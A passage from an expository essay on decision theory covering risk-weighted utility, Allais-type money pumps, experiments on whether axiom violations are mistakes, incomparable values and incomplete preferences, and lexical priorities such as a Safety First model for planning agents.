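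Buchak's theory gives up independence but keeps statewise dominance, since improving a result in some state never lowers any of the probabilities in the formula. It therefore doesn't help Diamond's doctor. If *u*(*R*) = *u*(*B*), the possible improvement is 0, and weighting it by *r*(½) leaves it at 0, so the toss is exactly as good as either patient getting the dose. If Rosa's need is slightly greater, the toss ranks between those two outcomes. Although the theory was designed to allow caution about risk, it rules out the preference for a fair lottery just as expected utility theory does.

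To represent the doctor, a model has to value the chances themselves. Bradley and Stefánsson suggest that chances of a good have diminishing marginal value, so an even chance of the dose is worth more than half as much as the dose itself. Suppose, for example, that a chance *q* is worth √*q* to a patient. Giving Rosa the dose is then worth 1 + 0 = 1 in total. A coin toss gives each patient a chance worth about 0.71, for a total of about 1.41, which is more than any other split of the chances would give. Bradley and Stefánsson leave open whether this means abandoning statewise dominance or writing chances into the outcomes. Writing them in is an unusually awkward kind of redescription, because each outcome then includes its own probability. "Rosa gets the dose after having had an even chance of it" can't be the result of an act that gives her the dose for certain.

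### What happens to plans

Accommodating these preferences causes a problem when an agent makes decisions one after another. Suppose the agent with *r*(*p*) = *p*² draws one of the 100 tickets. Tickets 12–100 pay $1 million immediately. If she draws one of tickets 1–11, someone tells her only that her ticket is in that range and lets her either take $1 million or keep the ticket, which pays $5 million unless it is number 1.

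Before the draw, planning to take the million amounts to choosing *A*, which scores 1, and planning to keep the ticket amounts to choosing *B*, which scores 0.9901. She therefore plans to take the million. Suppose she then draws one of tickets 1–11. Keeping it now gives her a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million, which scores (10/11)² × 2 ≈ 1.65, while the million scores 1. She therefore keeps the ticket, although she had planned to take the million if she drew one of these tickets.

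Changing the numbers wouldn't help her. In a second draw, tickets 12–100 pay nothing. Anyone with Allais's preferences will plan to take the million in the first draw (*A* over *B*) and to keep the ticket in the second (*D* over *C*). But once she holds one of tickets 1–11, she has the same two options in both draws. If she looks only at what can still happen, she has to choose the same way in both, so she will depart from one of her plans.

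This argument needs two assumptions. The first is memorylessness, which decision theorists also call "consequentialism", though they don't mean the moral theory. The second, which Bradley and Stefánsson call "Reduction", is that a plan is exactly as good as a single act with the same result in every state.

An agent who foresees the problem can still lose money. Suppose somebody offers her $1 million less a small fee, with a utility of 0.995, if she gives up her place before the draw. She predicts that she would keep a low ticket, so the draw is worth only 0.9901 to her, and she accepts. She could have had the full million without paying the fee by taking it whenever it was offered. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) defines a money pump as a case like this, in which an otherwise rational agent pays for something she could have kept for free, although she knew in advance what choices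 she would face. Gustafsson believes there are compelling arguments of this kind for completeness, transitivity and independence, and one that almost qualifies for continuity.

Defenders of Allais's preferences disagree about which step to reject. In a 1990 book, Edward McClennen defended *resolute* choice, in which an agent adopts the best plan at the start and sticks to it. A resolute agent takes the million when she draws a low ticket, and nobody can pump her. She has to reject memorylessness, because if she considered only what lay ahead she would keep the ticket. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) quotes Machina, who rejects memorylessness because it is "essentially a dynamic version of the very separability that non-expected utility maximizers reject". Someone who thinks the value of one part of a gamble depends on the other parts has no reason to ignore those parts once they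 can no longer happen.

Gustafsson assumes the opposite principle, which he calls "Decision-Tree Separability", for most of his book and defends it near the end. The assumption is natural for someone holding a low ticket. Tickets 12–100 have been ruled out, and it seems odd to turn down a gamble she now prefers because of money she would have received if she had drawn one of them.

Another reply is to accept memorylessness but deny that paying the fee is a sign of irrationality. At the start, the agent can't make her later self take the million, so the free million isn't available to her. Gustafsson answers a similar objection to his argument against circular preferences. He agrees that the first choice is reasonable but criticizes the preferences that put the better plan out of the agent's reach. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) questions whether such an argument can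 work. If an agent cares about the shape of a gamble for its own sake, the money she ends up with doesn't by itself show that she has done badly by her own standards.

### Turning down free information

In 1988 the decision theorist Peter Wakker pointed out a related problem, which is that agents who break independence will sometimes refuse free information. Suppose our agent must choose between *A* and *B*, and someone offers to tell her first whether the ticket is one of the high numbers. If she refuses, she picks *A*, which scores 1. If she listens, a high ticket makes the choice irrelevant, and a low one leads her to pick *B*. Listening therefore amounts to choosing *B*, which scores 0.9901, so she would pay a little to stay ignorant. An agent who maximises expected utility never has to refuse free information, because on average it can't lower the value of her best available act.

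Buchak accepts that cautious agents may refuse free evidence and denies that this makes them irrational. Evidence can mislead a person who responds to it sensibly, leaving her worse off. Here, news of a low ticket leads the agent to gamble, and in one case out of eleven she gets nothing instead of a million. An agent who gives extra weight to bad results will give it to this one too, and so may prefer not to have the news.

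For the doctor, avoiding information is part of an ordinary fair procedure. Suppose the coin has landed but is still under her hand. She can announce that heads means Rosa and tails means Boris, and both patients have an even chance as far as anyone in the room knows. If a colleague tells her, before she has assigned the sides, that the coin landed heads, she has to toss it again. Bradley and Stefánsson note that an agent who prefers to randomise will both avoid information in some situations and care about when uncertainty is resolved. Few people would criticise a referee for either when he asks the captains to call before looking at the coin.

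Resolute choice is also easier to defend for Machina's mother than for the agent with the ticket. She refuses a second toss because she has already given Benjamin an even chance, which is a fact about how she has treated him. If she ignored that fact, she would go on tossing forever, and anyone who charged her a penny a toss could use her as a money pump. Giving up memorylessness is therefore close to stating the value of fairness correctly, but for caution about money it requires the agent to care about tickets she didn't draw, which needs more defence.

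### Values or errors?

A model that excludes the Allais choices has a serious fault only if those choices reflect what people value. Leonard Savage, whose version of expected utility theory contains an axiom similar to independence, thought his own choices did not. When Allais gave him the problem in Paris in 1952, Savage chose *A* and *D*. He later arranged the payoffs by ticket, as in the table above, and saw that tickets 12–100 couldn't matter. He switched from *D* to *C* and wrote that he had corrected an error.

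Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested in 1974 whether other people would do the same. They gave 29 subjects a pair of Allais choices, showed them an argument for the pattern they hadn't chosen, and let them choose again. Afterwards, 17 of the 29 chose as Allais would. The sample was small and the money was imaginary, but Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, point to recent experiments with more subjects and real payments that had the same result. In one of these, with 147 subjects, the share who broke the axiom was about 41% both before and after reading the arguments, although many subjects switched. Of the 60 who had broken the axiom, 32 obeyed it after reading Savage's argument, while 33 of the 87 who had obeyed it broke it after reading Allais's.

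Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people about the axioms before asking about any gambles. Their 110 laboratory subjects, mostly students at Ohio State University, saw six axioms as simple diagrams in which coloured circles stood for lotteries. For each axiom, subjects decided whether to let the rule choose for them or to choose for themselves, and the decision could affect their pay. Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each axiom, to check that people weren't just agreeing with whatever they saw. Eighty-three percent of subjects chose to follow independence, and 14% chose to follow its opposite.

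The subjects then chose between real lotteries with prizes of up to $30, and 75% of those who had selected independence broke it at least once. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule and their choices side by side. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything alone. Nielsen and Rehbeck later ran a shorter version online with 500 people, covering independence and its opposite. The table shows what people did about each conflict:

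| Rule in conflict with choices | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms, laboratory | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
| Opposite of independence, laboratory | 29 | 24% | 28% | 38% | 10% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% | 5% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% | 6% |

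The first row supports Savage. People who resolved a conflict with an axiom were more than three times as likely to change their choices as to drop the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck take this as evidence that violations are often mistakes. The rows for independence give much weaker support. Subjects changed their choices in about a third of conflicts, and online subjects did so just as often when the rule was the *opposite* of independence, which nobody has a good reason to follow. Online subjects with above-average scores on a test of reflective thinking were about as likely to drop independence (30%) as to change their choices (27%). Those with below-average scores changed their choices twice as often as they dropped the axiom.

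Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory data, accounting for the same person often appearing several times. They found that people revised their choices to fit an axiom more readily than to fit its opposite in only two cases, transitivity and the condition that the mango-loving guest broke. They found no such effect for independence, in the laboratory or online. Their new experiment, with 451 people, tested only the guest's condition and confirmed the result, with a smaller effect.

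People may leave a conflict alone without standing up for a value. In the laboratory, subjects also left unchanged 49% of their violations of first-order stochastic dominance, a rule that forbids choosing a lottery with a lower chance of reaching every prize level. 90% of subjects selected this axiom, more than any of the other five, and it is hard to think of a value that would lead someone to endorse it and then knowingly break it. Confusion or fatigue is a more likely cause. In the case of independence, Bayle and colleagues offer two explanations, that people reject the axiom and that mixtures of lotteries are too complicated for them to notice the violation, but the revision data can't distinguish between them.

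Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the design so that subjects were more likely to notice reasons for breaking an axiom. They dropped the opposite axioms because these may have made the standard ones look good by comparison. They showed subjects what each option would pay in each state, so that subjects could see where they might regret a choice. They also let all subjects revise everything, whether or not they had endorsed the axiom at the start. They counted a violation as a mistake if the subject ended up endorsing the axiom and obeying it, and as intentional if she ended up rejecting the axiom and still breaking it.

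Among 237 subjects at the University of Bonn, about 70% of the violations that fitted one of these descriptions were intentional. The experiment did not test full independence, but one of its four axioms was branch independence. This axiom says that if two gambles share a payoff with the same probability, replacing that payoff in both never changes which gamble is preferred. The Allais choices violate it. Only 40% of subjects endorsed the axiom at first, compared with 82% in Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory, and intentional violations of it significantly outnumbered mistakes. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's data, by contrast, subjects changed their choices in 55% of the 22 conflicts with branch independence and never dropped the axiom. How people judge an axiom seems to depend a good deal on whether they see it as an abstract diagram or next to a gamble they might regret.

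Some violations of independence probably have little to do with principles. *Comparison of independence axiom violations across primates* (2025) describes experiments in which humans and monkeys faced choices with matching payoff structures. Both species violated independence over a wide range of probabilities, and some people's violations correlated with the monkeys' choices, which suggests a shared mechanism. That mechanism might also underlie preferences that people would endorse on reflection, but its existence isn't evidence that they would.

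Some people give up the Allais choices when they understand the argument against them, and others understand it and keep them. For attitudes to risk, then, the evidence supports neither Savage's view that violations of independence are errors nor a general claim that people value certainty for its own sake. A model that requires independence excludes a considered preference of the second group, while a model with a risk function fitted to everybody's first choices would treat the first group's mistakes as values. To tell the two groups apart, a modeller has to show people the conflict and let them revise their choices, and even then the result may depend on how the conflict is presented.

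None of these experiments tested fairness, because subjects chose between gambles for their own money and no one else had a claim to the prize. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that others could use their method to study rules of social choice, and Diamond's case would fit it well. Subjects would first say whether they wanted statewise dominance to determine their choices, then allocate a dose between two equally needy patients, and then see the table for heads and tails next to their own decision. If most of them still tossed the coin, it would be hard to describe the preference as a mistake in reasoning about probabilities, because they would have seen the whole argument against it, which takes only three rows.

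## Can an agent hold two goods to be incomparable?

The doctor in Diamond's case was indifferent about which patient got the dose. People who face hard choices often have no preference either, but many of them would not call themselves indifferent. The completeness axiom excludes such people because it requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them.

### A small raise

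In an example by the philosopher Joseph Raz, a person can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Suppose that after months of thought she prefers neither, and a law firm then offers her an extra $1,000 a year. She would rather have the legal career with the raise than without it, but the raise doesn't settle her choice between law and music.

If Nadia had been indifferent between law and music, the raise would have made her prefer law. Indifference means that *u*(law) = *u*(music), and since *u*(law with the raise) > *u*(law), *u*(law with the raise) would also be greater than *u*(music). So she wasn't indifferent, and no single utility function fits her. Philosophers call this the *small-improvement argument*. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Incommensurable Values*, Andersson and Hsieh (2025) find a hint of it in Savage's 1954 work and a version in a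 1958 paper by Luce, who attributed it to Raiffa.

Decision theorists say that Nadia has a *preferential gap* between the two careers. Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) contrasts gaps with indifference. Someone choosing between two pots of ten dollar bills is indifferent, because adding a bill to either pot would make them prefer it. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have no preference after a dollar is added to the egg. If both people have to choose, an observer who sees only what they took can't tell a gap from indifference. The forced comparisons that developers use to train language models have the same problem.

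Some gaps in a person's ranking of goods come from commitment rather than from difficulty in comparing them. Raz imagines somebody offering you a large sum to leave your spouse for a month. Many people would be indignant, and Raz thinks this is partly because being a companion requires refusing to trade companionship for money. He doesn't mean that companionship is worth more than any sum. That would be a strict priority, which is a complete ranking and raises different problems.

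### Rival explanations

Raz calls the two careers *incommensurable*, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. *Value Incommensurability* (Andersson and Herlitz, 2022) traces this use of the word to a 1958 lecture by Isaiah Berlin, who suggested that different kinds of liberty might conflict because they are absolute values with no common measure.

Ruth Chang thinks that such things can be compared even when neither is better and they aren't equally good. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Imagine a row of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before. The last is plainly less creative than Mozart, and so comparable with him. Chang holds that one small step along a single dimension can't make comparable things incomparable, so each sculptor back along the row, including Michelangelo, is also comparable with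 Mozart. Since neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative and they aren't equally creative, she concludes that they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being *on a par*. Step-by-step reasoning of this kind is risky when words are vague, because a change that never seems to matter in one step can matter over many, as when hairs are added one at a time to a bald man's head.

John Broome thinks vagueness explains all apparent cases of incomparability. "Better than" has borderline cases, as "bald" does, so it can be indeterminate whether law is better than music, worse or equally good. Broome also argues that vagueness rules out incommensurability. His argument relies on a principle that several philosophers have challenged with counterexamples, and Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Incommensurability and Vagueness* describes a formal model of value that allows both.

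Ignorance about which career is better for her is a simpler possible explanation, but it explains why the raise leaves Nadia undecided only if she can't put probabilities on how well each career would turn out. If she can, expected utility theory gives each career an average value. If the two averages happened to be equal, the extra $1,000 would break the tie.

These disagreements matter less to a modeller than to a philosopher. If "better" is vague, it can be made precise in several acceptable ways, each of which gives a complete ranking. If two careers are on a par, then on Rabinowicz's analysis a rational person may prefer either, so there are again several acceptable rankings. In both cases, as in Raz's, the natural fix is to replace the single ranking with a set of rankings.

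### A set of utility functions

The patch drops completeness and keeps transitivity, independence and a weaker form of continuity. The agent has a set *U* of utility functions instead of one, and

*X* ≽ *Y* exactly when *u*(*X*) ≥ *u*(*Y*) for every *u* in *U*.

In *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, Aryal (2025) credits this treatment of lotteries to Robert Aumann (1962) and to Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok, who developed it in 2004. When there are finitely many options, finitely many linear inequalities describe all the utility functions compatible with the agent's preferences, so standard methods can compute with them.

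Suppose one of Nadia's functions emphasises security and the other emphasises music, and an extra $10,000 a year adds 1 to either:

| Option | *u*₁ (security) | *u*₂ (music) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 6 | 4 |
| Law with a $1,000 raise | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| Music | 5 | 7 |

The raise makes law better on both functions, so Nadia prefers law with the raise to law without it. Music scores lower than either legal career on *u*₁ and higher on *u*₂, so she has a gap between music and each of them. But with a raise of $30,000 or more, law would score at least 7 on *u*₂ and she would prefer it to music. If the firm instead cut the salary by $10,000 or more, she would prefer music.

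An agent with complete preferences would have to combine the two columns into one score. With a weight of ¾ on *u*₁ and ¼ on *u*₂, law and music both score 5.5, and any raise would break the tie. Nadia has no such weights. Doubling every number in the *u*₁ column would leave her preferences unchanged, so the model doesn't determine how much security is worth a given amount of music.

The patch also covers a case of Aumann's that *Money-Pump Arguments* describes. Someone prefers cocoa to a gamble between coffee and tea when coffee is likely, and prefers the gamble when coffee is unlikely, but no probability makes her indifferent. Let coffee be worth 0 and tea 1, and let cocoa be worth 0.4 on one function and 0.6 on the other. She then prefers cocoa when the chance of coffee is 60% or higher and the gamble when it is 40% or lower, and in between she has a gap. The usual continuity axiom requires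 a point of indifference, so the patch needs a weaker version.

However, the model often leaves the choice open. If Nadia can have any of the three careers in the table, none is at least as good as both of the others. Sen's remedy requires only that she choose an option that no alternative beats. This rules out law without the raise and permits the other two, but the model can't predict which of them she will take. Adding more functions makes this worse, because a new function can make two ranked options incomparable but can't rank options that were already incomparable. A model with a function for everything people care about might therefore rank very few options against each other.

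Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) nevertheless maintain in *Small amendment arguments* that small-improvement cases need not threaten rational choice, and arguably do so only if the agent's preferences are complete. Nadia's judgements would be intransitive if she had no gaps in her preferences.

### Trading down one step at a time

A more serious objection is that an agent with gaps can end up worse off through choices that each seem acceptable. Suppose Nadia has an offer of law with the raise. She may swap it for music, because she doesn't prefer law with the raise to music. She may then swap music for law *without* the raise, because she doesn't prefer music to that either. She has lost $1,000 a year, and this can happen even if she knew in advance which swaps were coming. Chang suggested this money pump in 1997.

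Nadia can avoid the loss, since she could just as well refuse either swap. Thornley proposes a rule that guarantees she will, under which an agent never chooses an option it strictly disprefers to one it has already turned down. Once Nadia has given up law with the raise, she may not take law without it, so she keeps music.

Thornley argues that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose an agent rejected option *A*, and the rule then forbade *B* for being worse than *A*, leaving only *C*, which was worse than *B*. By transitivity, *C* would also be worse than *A*, so an agent that looked ahead would have taken *A*.

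Thornley disputes a claim common in writing on AI safety, that theorems show that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to choose strategies worse than others available to it. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is not about such strategies, and money-pump arguments rest on assumptions that one can deny. Completeness is an especially important assumption because Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all rely on it. If an agent may have gaps in its preferences, those pumps don't show that it must obey those axioms.

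Gustafsson rejects rules like Thornley's. When Nadia decides whether to swap music for law, law with the raise is no longer available, and he regards it as a sunk cost that shouldn't affect her choice. He is assuming memorylessness, which resolute choosers reject to keep Allais's preferences. In his view, Nadia's mistake is the earlier swap of law with the raise for music, since it could lead to something worse and can't lead to anything she prefers.

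An agent who takes this precaution escapes the simple pump, but Gustafsson has a longer one for her. Nadia now holds an offer of law with a $2,000 raise and receives up to four further offers. The sequence ends as soon as she accepts one:

1. Law with a $1,000 raise
2. Law with no raise
3. Music
4. Music for $1,000 a year less

She reasons backwards from the last offer. At offer 4 she might accept or refuse, because she has a gap between the worse-paid music career and the law post she holds. At offer 3 she therefore takes music, since refusing could leave her with worse-paid music and can't lead to anything she prefers to music. So at offer 2 she is in effect choosing between law with no raise and music, and might take either. Refusing offer 1 could therefore leave her in law with no raise, and can't lead to anything she prefers to the $1,000 raise. She accepts offer 1 and loses $1,000 a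 year that she could have kept by refusing every offer.

The precaution looks odd here, because Nadia pays $1,000 a year to protect herself from a choice that will be her own. She does better with Thornley's rule. If she has refused music at offer 3, the rule forbids worse-paid music at offer 4, so she knows she would keep her $2,000 raise and can safely refuse every offer. Broome's account of choice lends the rule some support. As Andersson and Hsieh explain it, he thinks someone who chooses law over music also chooses it over less attractive musical careers, so a later switch to one of those makes sense only if she disowns her earlier decision.

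In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) develops a similar rule for choosing between whole plans, and proves that agents who follow it avoid plans that are worse than another available plan, even when they are uncertain about the world. But such a rule might slowly eliminate the gaps in an agent's preferences that it was meant to protect. Once Nadia has given up law with the raise, she behaves as if she preferred music to law without the raise. After many such choices, she might behave as if her preferences were complete.

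Petersen replies that picking one acceptable plan isn't the same as preferring it. Once a mule that can't compare hay with water sets off towards one of them, we can predict where it will end up, but either direction was acceptable at the start. When an agent meets choices it didn't foresee, its past choices can close some of the gaps in its preferences. Petersen proves that this happens only if new options appear, and that the number of mutually incomparable options limits how much of it can happen.

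It seems reasonable for Nadia to follow the rule, since most people would think it foolish to accept a job after turning down the same job at a higher salary. But to follow it, she has to remember what she has turned down, so she can't be memoryless.

### A raise in a sealed envelope

Caspar Hare raised a different problem in 2010, known as *opaque sweetening*. Suppose a coin toss determines which of two sealed envelopes contains a law post and which a music post. Whichever post is in the left envelope pays an extra $1,000 a year:

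| Envelope | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Law with the raise | Music with the raise |
| Right | Music | Law |

On each of Nadia's functions, the left envelope has an expected utility of 5.6 and the right one 5.5, so she has to prefer the left. Hare also thinks she should take it, because both envelopes give her an even chance of each career and the left one pays more. But she knows that she would lose this preference if she learned how the coin had landed, whatever the result. After heads she would be comparing law with the raise to music without it, and after tails, music with the raise to law without it. $1,000 is not enough to decide either comparison.

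This doesn't break statewise dominance, because the right envelope isn't at least as good as the left in either state. It is still strange, much as the doctor's coin toss is, because Nadia prefers the left envelope although it doesn't give her a better result in either state. Independence forbids the doctor's preference but requires Nadia's, because it implies that adding the raise to the law post improves an even gamble between law and music, and that adding it to the music post improves the gamble again. Those two steps turn the right envelope into the left one, so anyone who thinks the envelopes are incomparable has to give up independence as well as completeness.

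### Finding an option that is better on both counts

Sometimes an agent can avoid a dilemma by looking more closely at its options. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) models an agent that splits a broad option into more specific ones and evaluates each of them on every value. Suppose Nadia realises that "law" covers two jobs. A post at a large firm scores 5.5 on *u*₁ and 0.5 on *u*₂, while a four-day week at a small firm, which leaves time to play in an orchestra, scores 6.5 and 7.5. These average to the 6 and 4 she originally gave law, but the four-day week beats music on both functions. She can choose it without deciding how much security is worth how much music. This also helps people who think such weighing is wrong in principle, such as Kantians who hold that putting a price on a person violates human dignity.

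London and Mohseni prove that this kind of reflection has some chance of revealing an option that is best on every value. Their main condition is that the agent, before reflecting, gives some probability to a range of outcomes in which such an option exists. That comes close to assuming the conclusion, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the chance is large. They also assume that the agent's current valuation of an option equals the valuation it expects to have after reflection, so it can't expect its options to turn out better than they look.

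Reflection also takes time. London and Mohseni show that if each round lowers utility by a fixed amount and the expected gains shrink towards zero, the agent should continue as long as the expected gain is at least that amount. But they calculate that gain with a single utility function, which an agent with gaps in its preferences doesn't have.

No amount of reflection will resolve some dilemmas. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student during the Second World War who had to choose between joining the Free French forces in England and staying with his mother, who needed him. None of the ways he could stay with her would also let him fight in England.

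## Can one value come before all others?

Most parents would not sell a child at any price, and many people think it wrong to kill an innocent person whatever the benefit. Some also hold that no number of people spared a headache could justify letting one person die. People with such values rank one good above another and won't give up any of the first for any amount of the second, so their preferences have no gap like Nadia's between law and music. Philosophers call this ranking *lexical priority*, because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, note that many ethical theories contain such priorities. The continuity axiom of expected utility theory excludes them.

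### Values that people refuse to trade

In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) define protected values as those that resist trade-offs, particularly with money. They propose that these values come from rules about actions, so people care about whether they take part in a transaction, not just about its results.

This would explain some of the answers Lim and Baron got in 1996 when they asked about 230 students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States about 20 actions, such as exporting toxic waste to poorer countries. In 55% of answers, students said that nobody should allow the action under any circumstances. Those who gave this answer were less likely than those who merely opposed the action to say that it would be worse if twice as many people did it (36% against 50%), and more likely to think it wrong to own any investment in a company that did it (84% against 51%).

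In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) studied how people react to others who consider such trades. They recruited 127 students from political groups ranging from libertarian to Marxist and asked them about routine purchases, such as a house, and taboo ones, such as votes, organs or the right to adopt an orphan. On a seven-point scale, outrage averaged 2.68 for the routine purchases and 4.48 for the taboo ones, although the few libertarians in the sample hardly minded either kind.

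In a second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital director. In some versions, he could pay $1 million for a liver transplant to save Johnny, a five-year-old, or spend the money on other hospital needs. People were much more outraged if he spent it on other needs (5.41) than if he saved Johnny (2.45). When he saved Johnny, outrage was higher if he had thought about it for a long time (3.43) than if he had decided quickly (1.51). In other versions, Robert had to choose which of two dying boys would get the only liver, and thinking for a long time reduced outrage from 4.37 to 3.18.

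Lexical priority would explain this pattern. If lives come before money, Robert has nothing to think about in the first story. In the second, both options involve the same top value, so the choice can be hard.

### What happens when people think again

Refusals like these may be less absolute than they sound. Tetlock reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* (2003) that people often accept a taboo trade once somebody presents it as routine or tragic. For instance, Robert might say that the $1 million would save other patients. Ritov and Baron found in *Protected values and omission bias* (1999) that some people sacrifice a value more readily to prevent a loss than to make a gain.

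In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) asked 50 students about 13 actions, including cutting down an old-growth forest and buying clothes made by children. In 57% of cases, the students said that no benefit could ever justify the action. When asked to think of such a benefit, they did so in about half of these cases, but they withdrew only 10% of their refusals.

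Small probabilities had a larger effect in another of Baron and Leshner's experiments, in which 49 people decided whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that might kill a few people or wipe out a species. Some said that a particular harm was acceptable only if there was no chance of it, or not even then. Yet when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was 1 in 10 million, these people approved the wheat 43% of the time. At a chance of 1 in 10, they approved it 7.5% of the time.

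Other evidence suggests the opposite. In *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* (2004), Carmen Tanner and Douglas Medin described environmental choices in positive or negative terms. The wording strongly affected people with few protected values but had no effect on people with strong ones. The blog post *Tetlock and Taboo* summarises a survey in which 90% of people opposed markets in organs and adoption rights. Tetlock then asked them to suppose that the poor had vouchers, that everyone had a high guaranteed income and that every other method had failed, and 60% were still opposed.

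So some people who say "never" mean "only for a very large benefit", which an ordinary utility function can represent. People who accept a 1 in 10 million chance might be in this group. But Baron and Leshner note that these people might instead hold an absolute value and treat such a small chance as zero.

### From one number to several

Suppose a mother ranks "keep my child and receive $100" above "keep my child", and both above "lose my child". Continuity requires that some gamble between the best and worst outcomes be exactly as good as the middle one. But no probability makes her indifferent, because she rejects every gamble with any chance of losing the child, and if the chance is zero, she keeps the child and gets the $100, which she prefers.

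Giving the loss of the child a utility of minus infinity misrepresents the mother's preferences. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues observe that people with protected values seem to act as if they had infinite utilities, but doubt that the idea is coherent. One problem is that a 1% chance of the loss and a 99% chance of it would both have an expected utility of minus infinity. The mother would then have to be indifferent between them, but she plainly prefers the 1% chance.

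The mathematician Melvin Hausner found a better representation in 1954. As Shakerinava and colleagues state his theorem, preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence exactly when some utility function assigns each outcome a vector, or list of numbers, so that the agent prefers the lottery with the higher expected vector. The agent compares vectors entry by entry, and the first difference decides. So (1, 0) beats (0, 1000), and (1, 5) beats (1, 4). If one entry is enough, continuity holds and the theorem reduces to von Neumann and Morgenstern's. If the mother's first entry is the chance that she keeps her child, she prefers a 1% risk of losing the child to a 99% risk, but won't accept either for money.

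These vectors are less tightly fixed than ordinary utilities. One can change the scale and zero point of each entry, and also add any multiple of an earlier entry to a later one, without changing the preferences they represent. The addition makes no difference because the later entry matters only when the earlier ones are equal.

### An agent that puts safety first

Hausner's theorem doesn't determine how many entries an agent needs. Shakerinava and colleagues describe a case in which the answer is two. Let *D* be a catastrophe, and call a lottery safe if it can't result in *D*. Their *Safety First* axiom says that for any safe lotteries *X* and *Y* and any probability *ε* > 0,

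*εD* + (1 − *ε*)*X* ≺ *Y*,

where ≺ means "is worse than". Any chance of the catastrophe, however small, makes a lottery worse than every safe one. They keep completeness, transitivity and independence, and require continuity only among safe lotteries.

Every lottery then has two parts, a probability *α* of avoiding the catastrophe and a safe lottery *X* for what happens if the agent avoids it. The lottery with the higher *α* is better. If two lotteries have the same *α*, we can ignore the catastrophe they share, by independence, and the one with the better safe lottery is better. Preferences over safe lotteries satisfy all four of the usual axioms, so an ordinary utility function *v* represents them. The vector for the whole lottery is (*α* − 1, *αv*(*X*)), so the catastrophe has the vector (−1, 0).

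For sequences of events, Shakerinava and colleagues add memorylessness. If an event *e* doesn't end the sequence and *τ* is everything that follows it, the two entries are

*u*₁(*e*, *τ*) = *u*₁(*τ*)

*u*₂(*e*, *τ*) = [1 + *u*₁(*τ*)] *r*(*e*) + *γ*(*e*)*u*₂(*τ*).

Here *r*(*e*) is the reward for the event and *γ*(*e*) is a positive multiplier that acts like a discount factor. The term in square brackets is the probability that the future is safe. A reward of 10 followed by a 20% chance of catastrophe and no other rewards is worth (−0.2, 8), because the agent counts the reward only if no catastrophe follows.

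In this model, a catastrophe cancels all earlier rewards and nothing after it makes any difference, so two murders are no worse than one. This matches the view of the students who thought that twice as many violations would be no worse, but it gives an agent who has killed once no reason not to kill again. If the first entry counted murders, the agent would have a reason, but it would also murder one person to prevent two other murders. To rule that out, the modeller has to record who does the killing, as with Carla's promises.

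Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate their model with a planning problem in which an agent has four steps to move between coloured states. Leaving a green, red or blue state carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, and grey states give rewards. From the green state, the agent goes left because it is safer, even though it gives up a high reward on the right. From the red state, both directions are equally safe, so it goes right, where the rewards are higher. The agent would choose a route with one risky move, which has a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe, over a route with two, which has an 81% chance, however large the rewards on the second route.

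A common alternative is a *constrained* Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises reward while keeping some expected harm within a limit. Suppose a courier may run at most a 5% risk of injuring someone. A slow route is harmless and earns 10, and a fast one has a 10% risk and earns 20. The best policy is to choose between them by tossing a coin, which earns 15 on average with a risk of exactly 5%. As with Diamond's doctor, the toss is better than either route alone, which violates independence.

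The best policy can also depend on where the courier might have started. She can take the fast route whenever she starts at the risky junction and stay within the limit if half of all trips begin somewhere harmless, but not if every trip begins at the junction.

An agent with lexical priorities takes the slow route in every case. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that lexicographic decision processes, unlike constrained ones, always have a policy that fixes one action for each state and is optimal from every starting point. Ordinary Markov decision processes have the same property, so it doesn't depend on continuity. However, the proof requires every entry's discount multiplier to be below 1, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the Safety First model, where the multiplier for safety is exactly 1 because a catastrophe tomorrow is as bad as one today. When the number of steps is fixed, one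 can still find the best policy by working backwards from the last step, though the best action may then depend on how many steps remain.

### When nothing is perfectly safe

Safety First works well when some options are completely safe. In ordinary life, hardly any are. Suppose Leila puts not killing anyone above everything else, and wants to visit her father in hospital. Even if she stays at home, a tile might fall from her roof and hit a passer-by:

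| Option | Chance of killing someone | Value if nobody dies | Score if a death costs 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 1 in 10 billion | 0 | −0.01 |
| Drive on back roads | 9 in 100 million | 60 | 51 |
| Drive on the main road | 10 in 100 million | 100 | 90 |

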